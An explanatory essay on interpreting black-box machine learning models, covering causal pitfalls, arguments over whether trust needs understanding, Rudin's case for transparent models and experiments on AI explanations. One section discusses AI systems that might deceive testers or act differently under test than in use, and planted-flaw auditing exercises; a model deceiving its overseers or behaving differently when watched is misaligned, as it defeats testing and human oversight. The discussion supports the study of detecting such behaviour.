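# Why interpreting black-box models matters: trust, generalisation and causal structure in data

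## What is a black-box model, and why would anyone want to interpret it?

A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but they cannot follow how it computes one from the other. The neural networks behind most current artificial intelligence are black boxes. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it gives a particular output. People want to interpret models so that they can judge when to rely on them and learn about the part of the world the data describe. A high test score alone is not enough for either purpose.

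### From data to predictions

In supervised learning, the most common way of building predictive models, an algorithm receives many past cases. Each case has features (the input variables) and a target (the quantity to predict). The algorithm searches for a function that predicts the target well from the features. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) work through an example in which an imaginary researcher, Laura, wants to use real records from Portuguese schools to predict pupils' mathematics grades on a scale from 0 to 20. The records hold 32 attributes of each pupil, including age, parents' education and the grade in Portuguese.

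Laura begins with a straight line and a single feature:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

For a pupil with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55, the model predicts a maths grade of 10.46. The prediction rises by 0.77 points for each further point in Portuguese, so a pupil with 15.55 in Portuguese has a predicted maths grade of 12.77. This is a transparent model, which means it is simple enough for a person to follow its computation.

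Then Laura tries a neural network on all the available features. A network of this type passes numbers through layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. With three layers, the whole model is

prediction = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

where x is the list of features, the W's are tables of weights, the b's are constants and the σ's are the fixed functions. The weights come from training. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure. A loss function measures how far predictions fall from the true targets, and the algorithm changes the weights step by step so that the average loss on the training cases goes down. Researchers then try the finished function on a test set, a group of cases that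 they kept out of training. If it does well they accept it, and usually put it to use. Otherwise they change the settings and train again.

On Laura's test set, the mean squared error is 16.0 for the line and 8.9 for the network, so the network is typically off by about three grade points instead of four. Some of that gain may come from the extra attributes rather than the network itself, since the line used only one attribute.

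Generalisation means performing well on cases outside the training set. A test set measures it provided that the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. In the school example, that means the same population of pupils and the same grading habits among teachers. Researchers normally ensure this by splitting one data set at random. Laura can then use the score to estimate how well the network will do on more pupils like these, but the score is little guide to how it will do on pupils in another country, or in the same schools after an exam reform. A difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to is called a distribution shift, and generalising across one is a separate and harder task.

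A random split can even hide the problem. Suppose the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs. An image classifier trained on some of the photographs might label every orange object a basketball, and it would score well on the rest, because the orange objects there are basketballs too. This example comes from the 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. Colour is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not in other settings. The classifier would label a pumpkin a basketball.

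### Why readable weights do not make a readable model

Laura can print every number in her network, but she still could not say what the network has learned about pupils.

Deep networks (networks with many layers) are hard to understand partly because they involve so many calculations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a computation epistemically opaque when it has too many relevant steps for a person to follow in reasonable time. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, apply the term both to the training of deep networks and to the path from one input to one output. But being able to follow every step would not help much, because the individual numbers have no meaning on their own. In the straight line, 0.77 is the strength of an association between two grades. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a high value of one particular weight in the network might raise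 the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

Larger parts of the network, such as neurons, are not much easier to interpret. Some neurons nearly stand for one recognisable thing, but others respond strongly to several unrelated things. One unit in a well-studied image network reacts to cat heads, car bodies and bees. A leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. These "internal features" are patterns inside the network, not input variables such as age. If a layer has fewer neurons than internal features, the features have to share neurons.

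Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. Its tools can now extract millions of internal features from a large model, but the explanations are often incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes them this way because researchers may find one real pathway to a behaviour without knowing how many others contribute.

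Stein and Raidl also distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing which real-world patterns the trained function encodes, from learning opacity, which is not knowing how training arrived at that function. The engineers who run the training are often puzzled despite having full access to it, which is good evidence that lack of access doesn't fully explain the opacity.

### What people want beyond the score

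Many black-box models are used without anyone needing to interpret them. Peng (2017), in *When do we need interpretability?*, gives film recommendations as a case where only the result matters to the user, and the relation between air pollution and lung cancer as a case where the result alone is not enough. Lipton (2016), in the first version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed an explanation for such differences. People ask for interpretability when performance on a test set, which supervised learning formally optimises, does not match the real consequences of using the model.

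The usual evaluation measures need only predictions and true answers, so anyone can compute them for any supervised model, including a black box. If someone still wants an interpretation of a model with an excellent score, the score must be leaving out something they care about. Often nobody knows how to quantify it. For example, a firm that automates hiring wants productive employees and also wants to act ethically and legally, but there is no agreed function that measures how ethical a hiring decision is. In other cases the aim is easy to state, but the data are unsuitable because the model will be used under different conditions from those it was trained in.

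This seems to explain why people want interpretability, at least where the demand is worth taking seriously. (Lipton also notes that some people just feel more at ease with a model they understand.) It does not follow that interpretation can supply what the score leaves out. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that we can state each goal without mentioning interpretability, and should then pursue it directly. For example, a hospital that worries about a distribution shift could test the model on patients from elsewhere. Beisbart and Räz find this conclusion too quick, since understanding may be useful in the way money is, as a means to many ends at once. That is a fair reply in general, but for any given aim, somebody still has to show that looking into the model helps, and that it helps more than pursuing the aim directly.

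The aims of interpretability that Lipton found in the literature are trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Lipton doesn't group them, but they can be sorted into those about whether people can rely on the model and those about what people can learn from it.

Trust, transferability and fairness mostly concern whether people can rely on a model. Trust is the hardest of them to define. If it means confidence that the predictions will be accurate, then an accurate enough model can be trusted without being interpreted. Trust requires more than accuracy when the training objective differs from the real one. A police force may trust a model to forecast crime accurately without trusting it to account for racial bias in its training data, or for the way its own forecasts keep sending officers to neighbourhoods they already over-police. Trust can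 also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control does not make the results worse if the model fails only where people fail too, but people have a reason to keep watching if it fails on cases they find easy. In all these senses, trust is warranted only if the model will perform well in its intended use, and feeling confident in the model does not prove that it will.

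Transferability is generalisation to unfamiliar conditions, including those created by the model's own use. Lipton's best-known illustration is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Fairness is included because measuring a model's accuracy gives little assurance that it does not discriminate by race. Fairness fits the grouping least well, since someone who has been refused a loan wants reasons they can examine and, if false, contest, rather than help deciding whether to rely on the bank's model.

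Causality and informativeness belong to the other question. Researchers fit models hoping to find clues about causes, even though the training objective rewards any association that reduces error. Informativeness is the broader aim that people should learn something from a model, or an interpretation of it, beyond the prediction. Lipton gives the example of a doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. The adviser could correctly name one conference, but the student would learn almost nothing that she could combine with her own knowledge. A diagnostic model that also points to similar past cases gives a doctor more useful information, even if its inner workings remain opaque.

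Other writers divide the field in roughly the same way. *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists three goals: improving a model, justifying it to other people, and discovering insights. Its example of discovery is a study that predicted almond yields and then worked out how fertiliser and other features affected the predicted yield. Barez and colleagues mention models for chess and Go, which may have learned solutions that their developers did not anticipate.

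Freiesleben and colleagues separate model audit from scientific inference and note that the two call for opposite attitudes. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against facts or norms they already have, while a scientist who hopes to learn from the model has to believe it. The model should therefore go through several rounds of audit and repair before scientists use it to draw conclusions about the world. Anyone who wants to learn from a model also needs to be able to rely on it, at least on the point they want to learn about.

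### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

"Interpretable" can describe different properties. Lipton divides them into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from the model after training.

Transparency comes at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, as when a node of a decision tree represents "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on previously unseen data. Deep networks generally had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote, and Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity may be irreducible.

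A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained model. It may be a text, a picture of what the network has learned, a map of the pixels that most influenced one classification, a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case, or a list of similar examples. These methods leave the black box unchanged, so it loses no accuracy. The risk is that an explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the model actually computes. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a game while another, trained on human players' explanations, produced reasons for them. Those reasons could sound plausible and have little to do with how the first model chose its moves. *what is interpretability*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, lists "persuasion of properties" among the purposes that such methods have served,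 perhaps by accident. In such cases, a picture convinces people that a model is sound even though the picture hardly depends on the model's parameters.

Lipton uses these distinctions to question the popular belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. The belief holds for algorithmic transparency. Simulatability depends on size, since nobody can hold a linear model with thousands of features in mind, and a compact network might be easier to step through. Networks can even be more decomposable, because they tend to work on raw or lightly processed features. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to reach similar accuracy, and a weight on such a feature may have no clear meaning.

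Even the weight on an ordinary feature can be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. This is probably because frail people are more likely both to get the vaccine and to catch flu. If the model has no information about frailty, vaccination acts as a proxy for it and can get a positive weight.

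This is a good argument against a blanket claim, but it does not show that a network with millions of weights is as easy to grasp as Laura's line. Lipton also grants that linear models have the better track record in the study of nature, though he knows of no theoretical reason for it. Still, the flu example shows that a perfectly readable model can mislead its reader about the world. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) writes that linear models, too, fail to separate essential from spurious correlations, and that they do not explain what dynamics in the world they depend on. Making the model simpler does not solve this, because the problem is about cause and effect.

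### Association, causation and three questions

Two variables are associated if knowing one helps to predict the other. One variable causes another if changing the first would change the second. A causal graph records assumptions about causes by showing each variable as a point and drawing an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects.

Several patterns in such a graph matter for interpreting a model. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. If educated parents help their children in both subjects, Portuguese and maths grades will rise together even if neither affects the other. A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. Tutoring in Portuguese might improve reading, which might then help with word problems in maths, making reading the mediator. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can create an association between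 them even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, if a scholarship goes to pupils who excel in at least one of the two subjects, any holder who is weak in Portuguese must be strong in maths. The grades can therefore be negatively correlated among scholarship holders, whatever their relationship among pupils overall.

The notation do(X = x) stands for an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases that happen to have the value x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution that would result if somebody gave every case that value. The two can differ greatly. For example, pupils who earn a high grade in Portuguese tend to do well in maths, but giving every pupil the same high grade in Portuguese by decree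 would not improve their maths.

When people ask whether a variable "matters", then, they may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can disagree.

Asking what a model does with a variable is a question about software, and one can answer it by changing the variable and watching the prediction. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on a large US health survey to predict whether people would die within five years. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Changing body mass index while keeping the other four the same therefore doesn't change the prediction.

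*How is the variable associated with the target in the data?* The model doesn't use body mass index, but body mass index is correlated with features the model does use, so it carries information about the outcome. Chen and colleagues computed importance scores with two methods, one of which gave body mass index exactly zero while the other gave it some of the credit. They see no contradiction, because the methods serve different users. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the model's decision. A biologist looking for genes related to a drug response cares much more about patterns in the data than about the particular model.

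*What would happen in the world if someone changed the variable?* Neither score shows whether losing weight would lengthen a life. In Freiesleben and colleagues' school example, Laura may want to know whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve pupils' maths. Laura generally cannot learn this from her network, however accurate it is, because it represents only how the variables go together when nobody intervenes. Freiesleben and colleagues also warn that many interpretability papers that discuss causality are about causal effects on the model's prediction, which need not be effects in the world. In credit scoring, for example, a borrower who gets a higher credit limit and spends no more than before improves one of the ratios used to calculate the score. The score may rise, but the borrower need not be any better able to repay.

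Interpretation can still suggest possible causal relationships. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes how researchers commonly take a non-causal relationship from a model as a hint, examine it with causal inference methods, and then confirm it by experiment.

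## Do we need to understand a model in order to trust it?

Lipton distinguished trust as confidence in a model's performance from trust as a feeling of ease with the model. Neither sense clearly gives us a reason to interpret the model. Measured accuracy can justify confidence in its performance without any interpretation, and although interpretation may well make people feel at ease, that feeling may serve no purpose.

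Feeling at ease with a machine without good grounds can do harm. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, recalls the fatal crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, whose pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. Too little trust can be as bad, as when the captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia left the computer's route, steered by hand and hit a reef. In both cases, people's trust did not match how the machine would perform. Experiments with users have found that a readable model can make this mismatch worse.

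Lipton's other two meanings, confidence that a model will meet its real objectives in real use and willingness to hand over control to it, seem to avoid the dilemma. Overall accuracy is not enough to decide whether to hand over control. Suppose a radiologist and a model each misread 100 scans in 1,000, so both are 90 per cent accurate. If they misread the same 100, the hospital loses nothing by letting the model work alone. If they misread different scans, the model working alone still makes 100 errors, but the radiologist would have read all of those scans correctly, so the hospital loses the chance to catch them.

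Neither of these meanings involves how the model works inside, though. The hospital can learn which scans the model misreads by comparing two lists of errors. So a better definition of trust doesn't settle whether we need to understand the model. Somebody still has to show that understanding it provides evidence about its future performance that testing can't provide, or can't provide at a reasonable cost.

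### The case that understanding is not needed

The best-known argument against requiring understanding comes from medicine. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, attributes it to the philosopher Alex John London. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, so doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Evidence-based medicine therefore ranks randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments at random, above arguments about mechanisms. London concludes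 that a diagnostic model should meet the same standard as a drug. If it has done well in proper trials, its opacity is no reason to reject it. The trials should measure patients' health as well as the model's accuracy, since better diagnoses do not always make patients better off.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from a theory of knowledge. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. In their version, computational reliabilism, four kinds of evidence can show that an algorithm is reliable: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. People can collect all of this evidence without following the computation, so a doctor can be justified in believing a black box's output.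 *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, allows for occasional mistakes if the algorithm is reliable overall.

Grote finds the four conditions too vague to apply, because Durán and Jongsma do not say how accurate or robust a medical model has to be. Under their formal definition, a reliable model only has to be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a very poor one would count as reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that someone can be justified in believing an output without being justified in acting on it.

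In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues for pursuing goals such as non-discrimination directly instead of through interpretability. Krishnan also argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a given technical property amounts to it. Krishnan concludes that people who talk of a "black box problem" have mistaken one possible solution for the problem, and so overlook other solutions.

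Shen tries to turn the position into a proof. A trained model is a function: given the same input (including the random seed, if it uses one), it always returns the same output. Trusting it is therefore a matter of predicting its behaviour. Shen makes this precise with a "trust contract", which specifies the data the model will face, the tasks on which people will judge it, and a rule for what counts as success. The degree of trust the model deserves is then

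P(the model fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

Shen then divides people's access to a model into four levels. At level 0 they do not know that the model exists. At level 1 they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent, at level 2 they can run it at will, and at level 3 they can also see how it works. Anyone at level 2 can try the model on any data and any task, which is enough to gather evidence for the probability above. So level 2 is sufficient, and interpretability, which only level 3 provides, is not necessary. Shen argues that interpretability is not sufficient either, since programmers still test a complicated program even after reading its code carefully.

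Being able to run a model on any data is not enough to test it, because people also need the data and the right answers to compare the outputs with. Shen admits that the work can take enormous effort in practice. Shen also grants that reading can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple, so running the model is not always necessary.

Babic and colleagues agree that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs. It weighs all the accepted factors properly, but also cuts a patient's chances of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. But the example also gives a reason to want understanding, because reading the algorithm exposes the flaw. Someone who had only the outcomes would need to have thought of recording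 the patients' cars to find it.

### Is a tested model like a tested drug?

The comparison with medicines works only if trial results carry over to everyday use about as well for models as for drugs. Grote denies that they do. When a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors often expect its results to hold outside the trial. But a model may do badly in another hospital in the same city, because the staff there label data differently, use other cameras or see different kinds of patients. One model outperformed expert ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade.

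The difference may only be one of degree, since philosophers also dispute how far the results of drug trials generalise. In the Thai hospital, the fault was in the lighting, and it was discovered by trying the model there, with no need to look inside it. A defender of London's view could simply ask for a new trial at each site.

But that is a much stricter requirement than drugs have to meet. Grote agrees that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation, but argues for understanding models because the alternatives are so hard. In principle, developers could train a model on data so varied that later inputs would hardly ever be new, or they could remove every misleading clue from the data. In medicine, however, privacy rules help to keep data sets small, and there are usually too many misleading clues to remove them all.

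Grote also objects that London's account leaves the doctor with little to do but defer to the model. A trial measures the model's average performance, but the doctor has to decide about one patient. If the two disagree about a rare disease and the doctor cannot tell what the model relied on, the doctor will find it hard to know when to overrule it. This raises Lipton's question about handing over control again, but a list of past errors may not answer it here because there are few past cases of rare diseases. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

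### Rudin's case for transparent models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision can take away people's freedom or harm their health, organisations should use a transparent model from the start instead of explaining a black box afterwards, as is usual. An explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because it could then replace the black box. People therefore have two models to check instead of one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help doctors who use a black box make more accurate decisions and justify them.

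Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score used in US bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs. If each input independently has a 1 per cent chance of being entered wrongly, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but many may not know that the score omits it.

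On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm found the rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that one would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

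Rudin argues that transparent models need not be less accurate than black boxes, particularly for structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning), though many people assume they must be. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results helped the team to correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but transparent models predicted defaults just as well.

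Rudin also has a theoretical argument. When data is limited, many different models are often almost equally accurate, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model.

How often that happens is an empirical question, and COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks. It is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin herself notes that, going by its documentation, it would be interpretable if it were public. We can therefore infer little from the success of the three rules about what people would lose by giving up a neural network. Shen replies that on many important tasks no transparent model has matched the best black boxes, and that the model that better fulfils its contract is more trustworthy. Babic and colleagues add that simple models are hard to build for text and images, and that an equally good one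 may sometimes not exist.

For images, Rudin offers a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was derived from. A person can see which comparisons the network made and how much each one counted. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so it is only partly transparent. Grote favours partly transparent designs like this for medicine and suspects that purely simple models are not feasible there.

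Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if a transparent model performs equally well. For tables of meaningful features, this rule seems right, and even her weaker proposal, that sellers of black boxes must report how accurate transparent models are on the same task, would settle many disputes. Both proposals help much less with large language models, because there is no transparent substitute to compare them with.

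### When a track record is enough

A record of good performance warrants trust by itself if the model's setting stays like the one in which people tested it, outcomes are plentiful and arrive soon enough to check, and people measure what they actually want. Pacemakers come close to meeting all three conditions. Shen mentions that patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device. They don't need to know anything about its circuits, because a pulse is quick to check and is very nearly what they care about.

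If the setting changes, a model's track record describes conditions that no longer exist. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk was right about patients who received the usual aggressive treatment. It would have been wrong once a hospital used it to decide who got that treatment. Testing it on more past patient records would not have revealed this, because they all predated the change. Inspecting the model could reveal that it relied on asthma, but foreseeing the failure also took medical knowledge of why those patients had survived.

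When few outcomes are known, a record without failures is weak evidence that a model is reliable. If a model fails with probability p on each case, independently, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To be 95 per cent confident that serious failures are rarer than one in a million, testers would therefore need about three million cases with known outcomes and no failures. Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether an applicant a bank turned down would have repaid the loan.

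Shen concedes that understanding is most useful here, because it can take much less data than testing, and sometimes none. This advantage applies mainly when understanding gives people a reason to distrust a model. If they can see that a model handles some phenomenon in the wrong way, they can expect it to fail there without waiting for the failures. It is harder to justify trust this way, since Shen points out that even dozens of signs that a model has learned the right things would not certify that it will perform well.

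A long record of success is a reason to trust a model only if success is measured correctly. COMPAS and the three rules predict arrests, but arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Both could predict arrests accurately and still repeat the bias in policing that worried Lipton. Shen advises refining the definition of the aim until people can measure it. But Shen also accepts that someone might see that a model is unfair before they can say which definition of fairness it violates, and understanding the model can help them see this.

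Sometimes an explanation of how a model works would not help either. Babic and colleagues argue that when an algorithm allocates scarce organs, people need a moral justification for how it distributes benefits and harms. Knowing how the algorithm computed that distribution does not provide one. They propose that people can trust a model that is reliable and morally justifiable, even if nobody can readily understand it.

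### Models that may behave differently under test

All of this assumes that a model's behaviour in tests is a fair sample of its behaviour in use. In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues that this may not be true of advanced AI systems. Developers set the conditions of training but do not design the resulting behaviour, so a system could develop a tendency to deceive people without anyone intending it. Testers can look for deception by interacting with the system, as Anthropic does, but a deceptive system's answers are unreliable evidence. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

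This exposes a gap in Shen's proof. A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still give different outputs in tests and in real use if something in the input differs. It could pass every test and misbehave later without breaking Shen's rule. Being able to run the model at will is enough only if testers can reproduce the inputs it will meet in use.

Amodei's remedy is an "MRI for AI" that would probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In 2025, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei strongly expected it to become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

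The evidence in the essay is encouraging but modest. In one exercise, a team deliberately put a flaw into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them. Researchers had found more than 30 million internal features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. With so many concepts still unidentified, a scan could find signs of deception, but finding none would be weak evidence that the model wasn't deceptive. Developers would have to test even a much better scan on models with known flaws and count how many it found, and any flaws they planted would have to resemble the ones that arise on their own.

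## Do explanations help people trust a model only when it is right?

Even a reliable model is sometimes wrong, so the person using it has to decide in each case whether to follow its advice. In most experiments, explanations have not led people to follow the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Many people hope for this effect because, for example, a doctor who can see why a model suggests a diagnosis should find it easier to notice a bad suggestion.

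### More trust and better-placed trust

Suppose that a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. Without explanations, a user follows the model in 49 of the 70 cases where it is right and in 12 of the 30 where it is wrong. With only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer, so the user decides 49 + 18 = 67 cases correctly. Explanations could change this in very different ways:

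| | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 49 | 12 | 61 | 67 |
| Persuasive explanations | 56 | 19 | 75 | 67 |
| Informative explanations | 56 | 5 | 61 | 81 |

With persuasive explanations, the user follows the model in 14 more cases, but the model is wrong in half of them, so the user's decisions get no better. With informative explanations, the user still follows the model in 61 cases but makes 14 more correct decisions.

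Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it. Explanations that were merely persuasive would produce the same correlation, so users' reported trust is weak evidence that a model's explanations are good.

Measuring accuracy can also mislead. If a model is much better than its users, anything that makes them defer to it will improve their decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier experiments in favour of explanations had this flaw. In one of them, people spotted deceptive reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy on their own and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87 per cent. A fair test has to measure people's responses to right and wrong advice separately,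 or use a model that is no better than its users. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong advice overreliance.

### Seeing how a simple model works

Rudin's case for transparent models suggests that people who can read a model should be good at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 1,250 people, who estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Most of them had help from a linear model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. On ordinary apartments all the versions gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

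People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature black box. On average, both groups would have done better by copying the model.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the weights had the information needed to spot the problem, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people with a black box did. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, and got the same result.

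Two further experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In one, participants estimated every price before they were shown the model. Those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw the weights in the earlier experiments. In the other, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared among participants who read a note pointing out that certain apartments were unusual.

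The participants were members of the public, and the finding about mistakes rests on very few unusual apartments. The participants also used the model to make one decision after another, which is a different task from auditing it before use. An engineer with an afternoon for such an audit might well question the weight the model gives to bathrooms.

### When people and the model are equally good

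Bansal and colleagues avoided the flaw in the earlier experiments by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. For the reviews, the largest bonuses went to people who scored above 90 per cent, so nobody could earn them by copying the AI.

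One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a percentage that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Other groups also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer. On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's confidence, which was also better than the AI scored alone. Adding the highlighted words gave 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. In none of the three tasks did explanations significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence, even when one of the researchers wrote them by hand.

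On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is the pattern in the "persuasive" row of the table, and the averages don't show it. On book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of those mistakes obvious and then learned to rely on the AI less.

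They also tried giving the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on the doubtful cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. A person who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

### What happens across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

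Whether pairing people with an AI improved accuracy depended on which was more accurate alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, and together they scored 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to how well the pair did.

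That last result compares experiments that differ in many other ways. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) more directly compares people who received AI advice with explanations and people who received the advice alone. Across 27 articles, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If people's scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that is a gain of less than one point. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero in those with the lowest. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly attributes most of the improvement on visual reasoning tasks to the AI's prediction and reports no significant differences among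 the kinds of extra support.

Perhaps people need practice before explanations can help them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, human–AI pairs did clearly worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). When they had both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3), but its 95 per cent interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

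Feedback could plausibly explain the difference, but the evidence is thin. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed in some other way that mattered. Bansal and colleagues also told participants after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't help more than showing the model's confidence alone.

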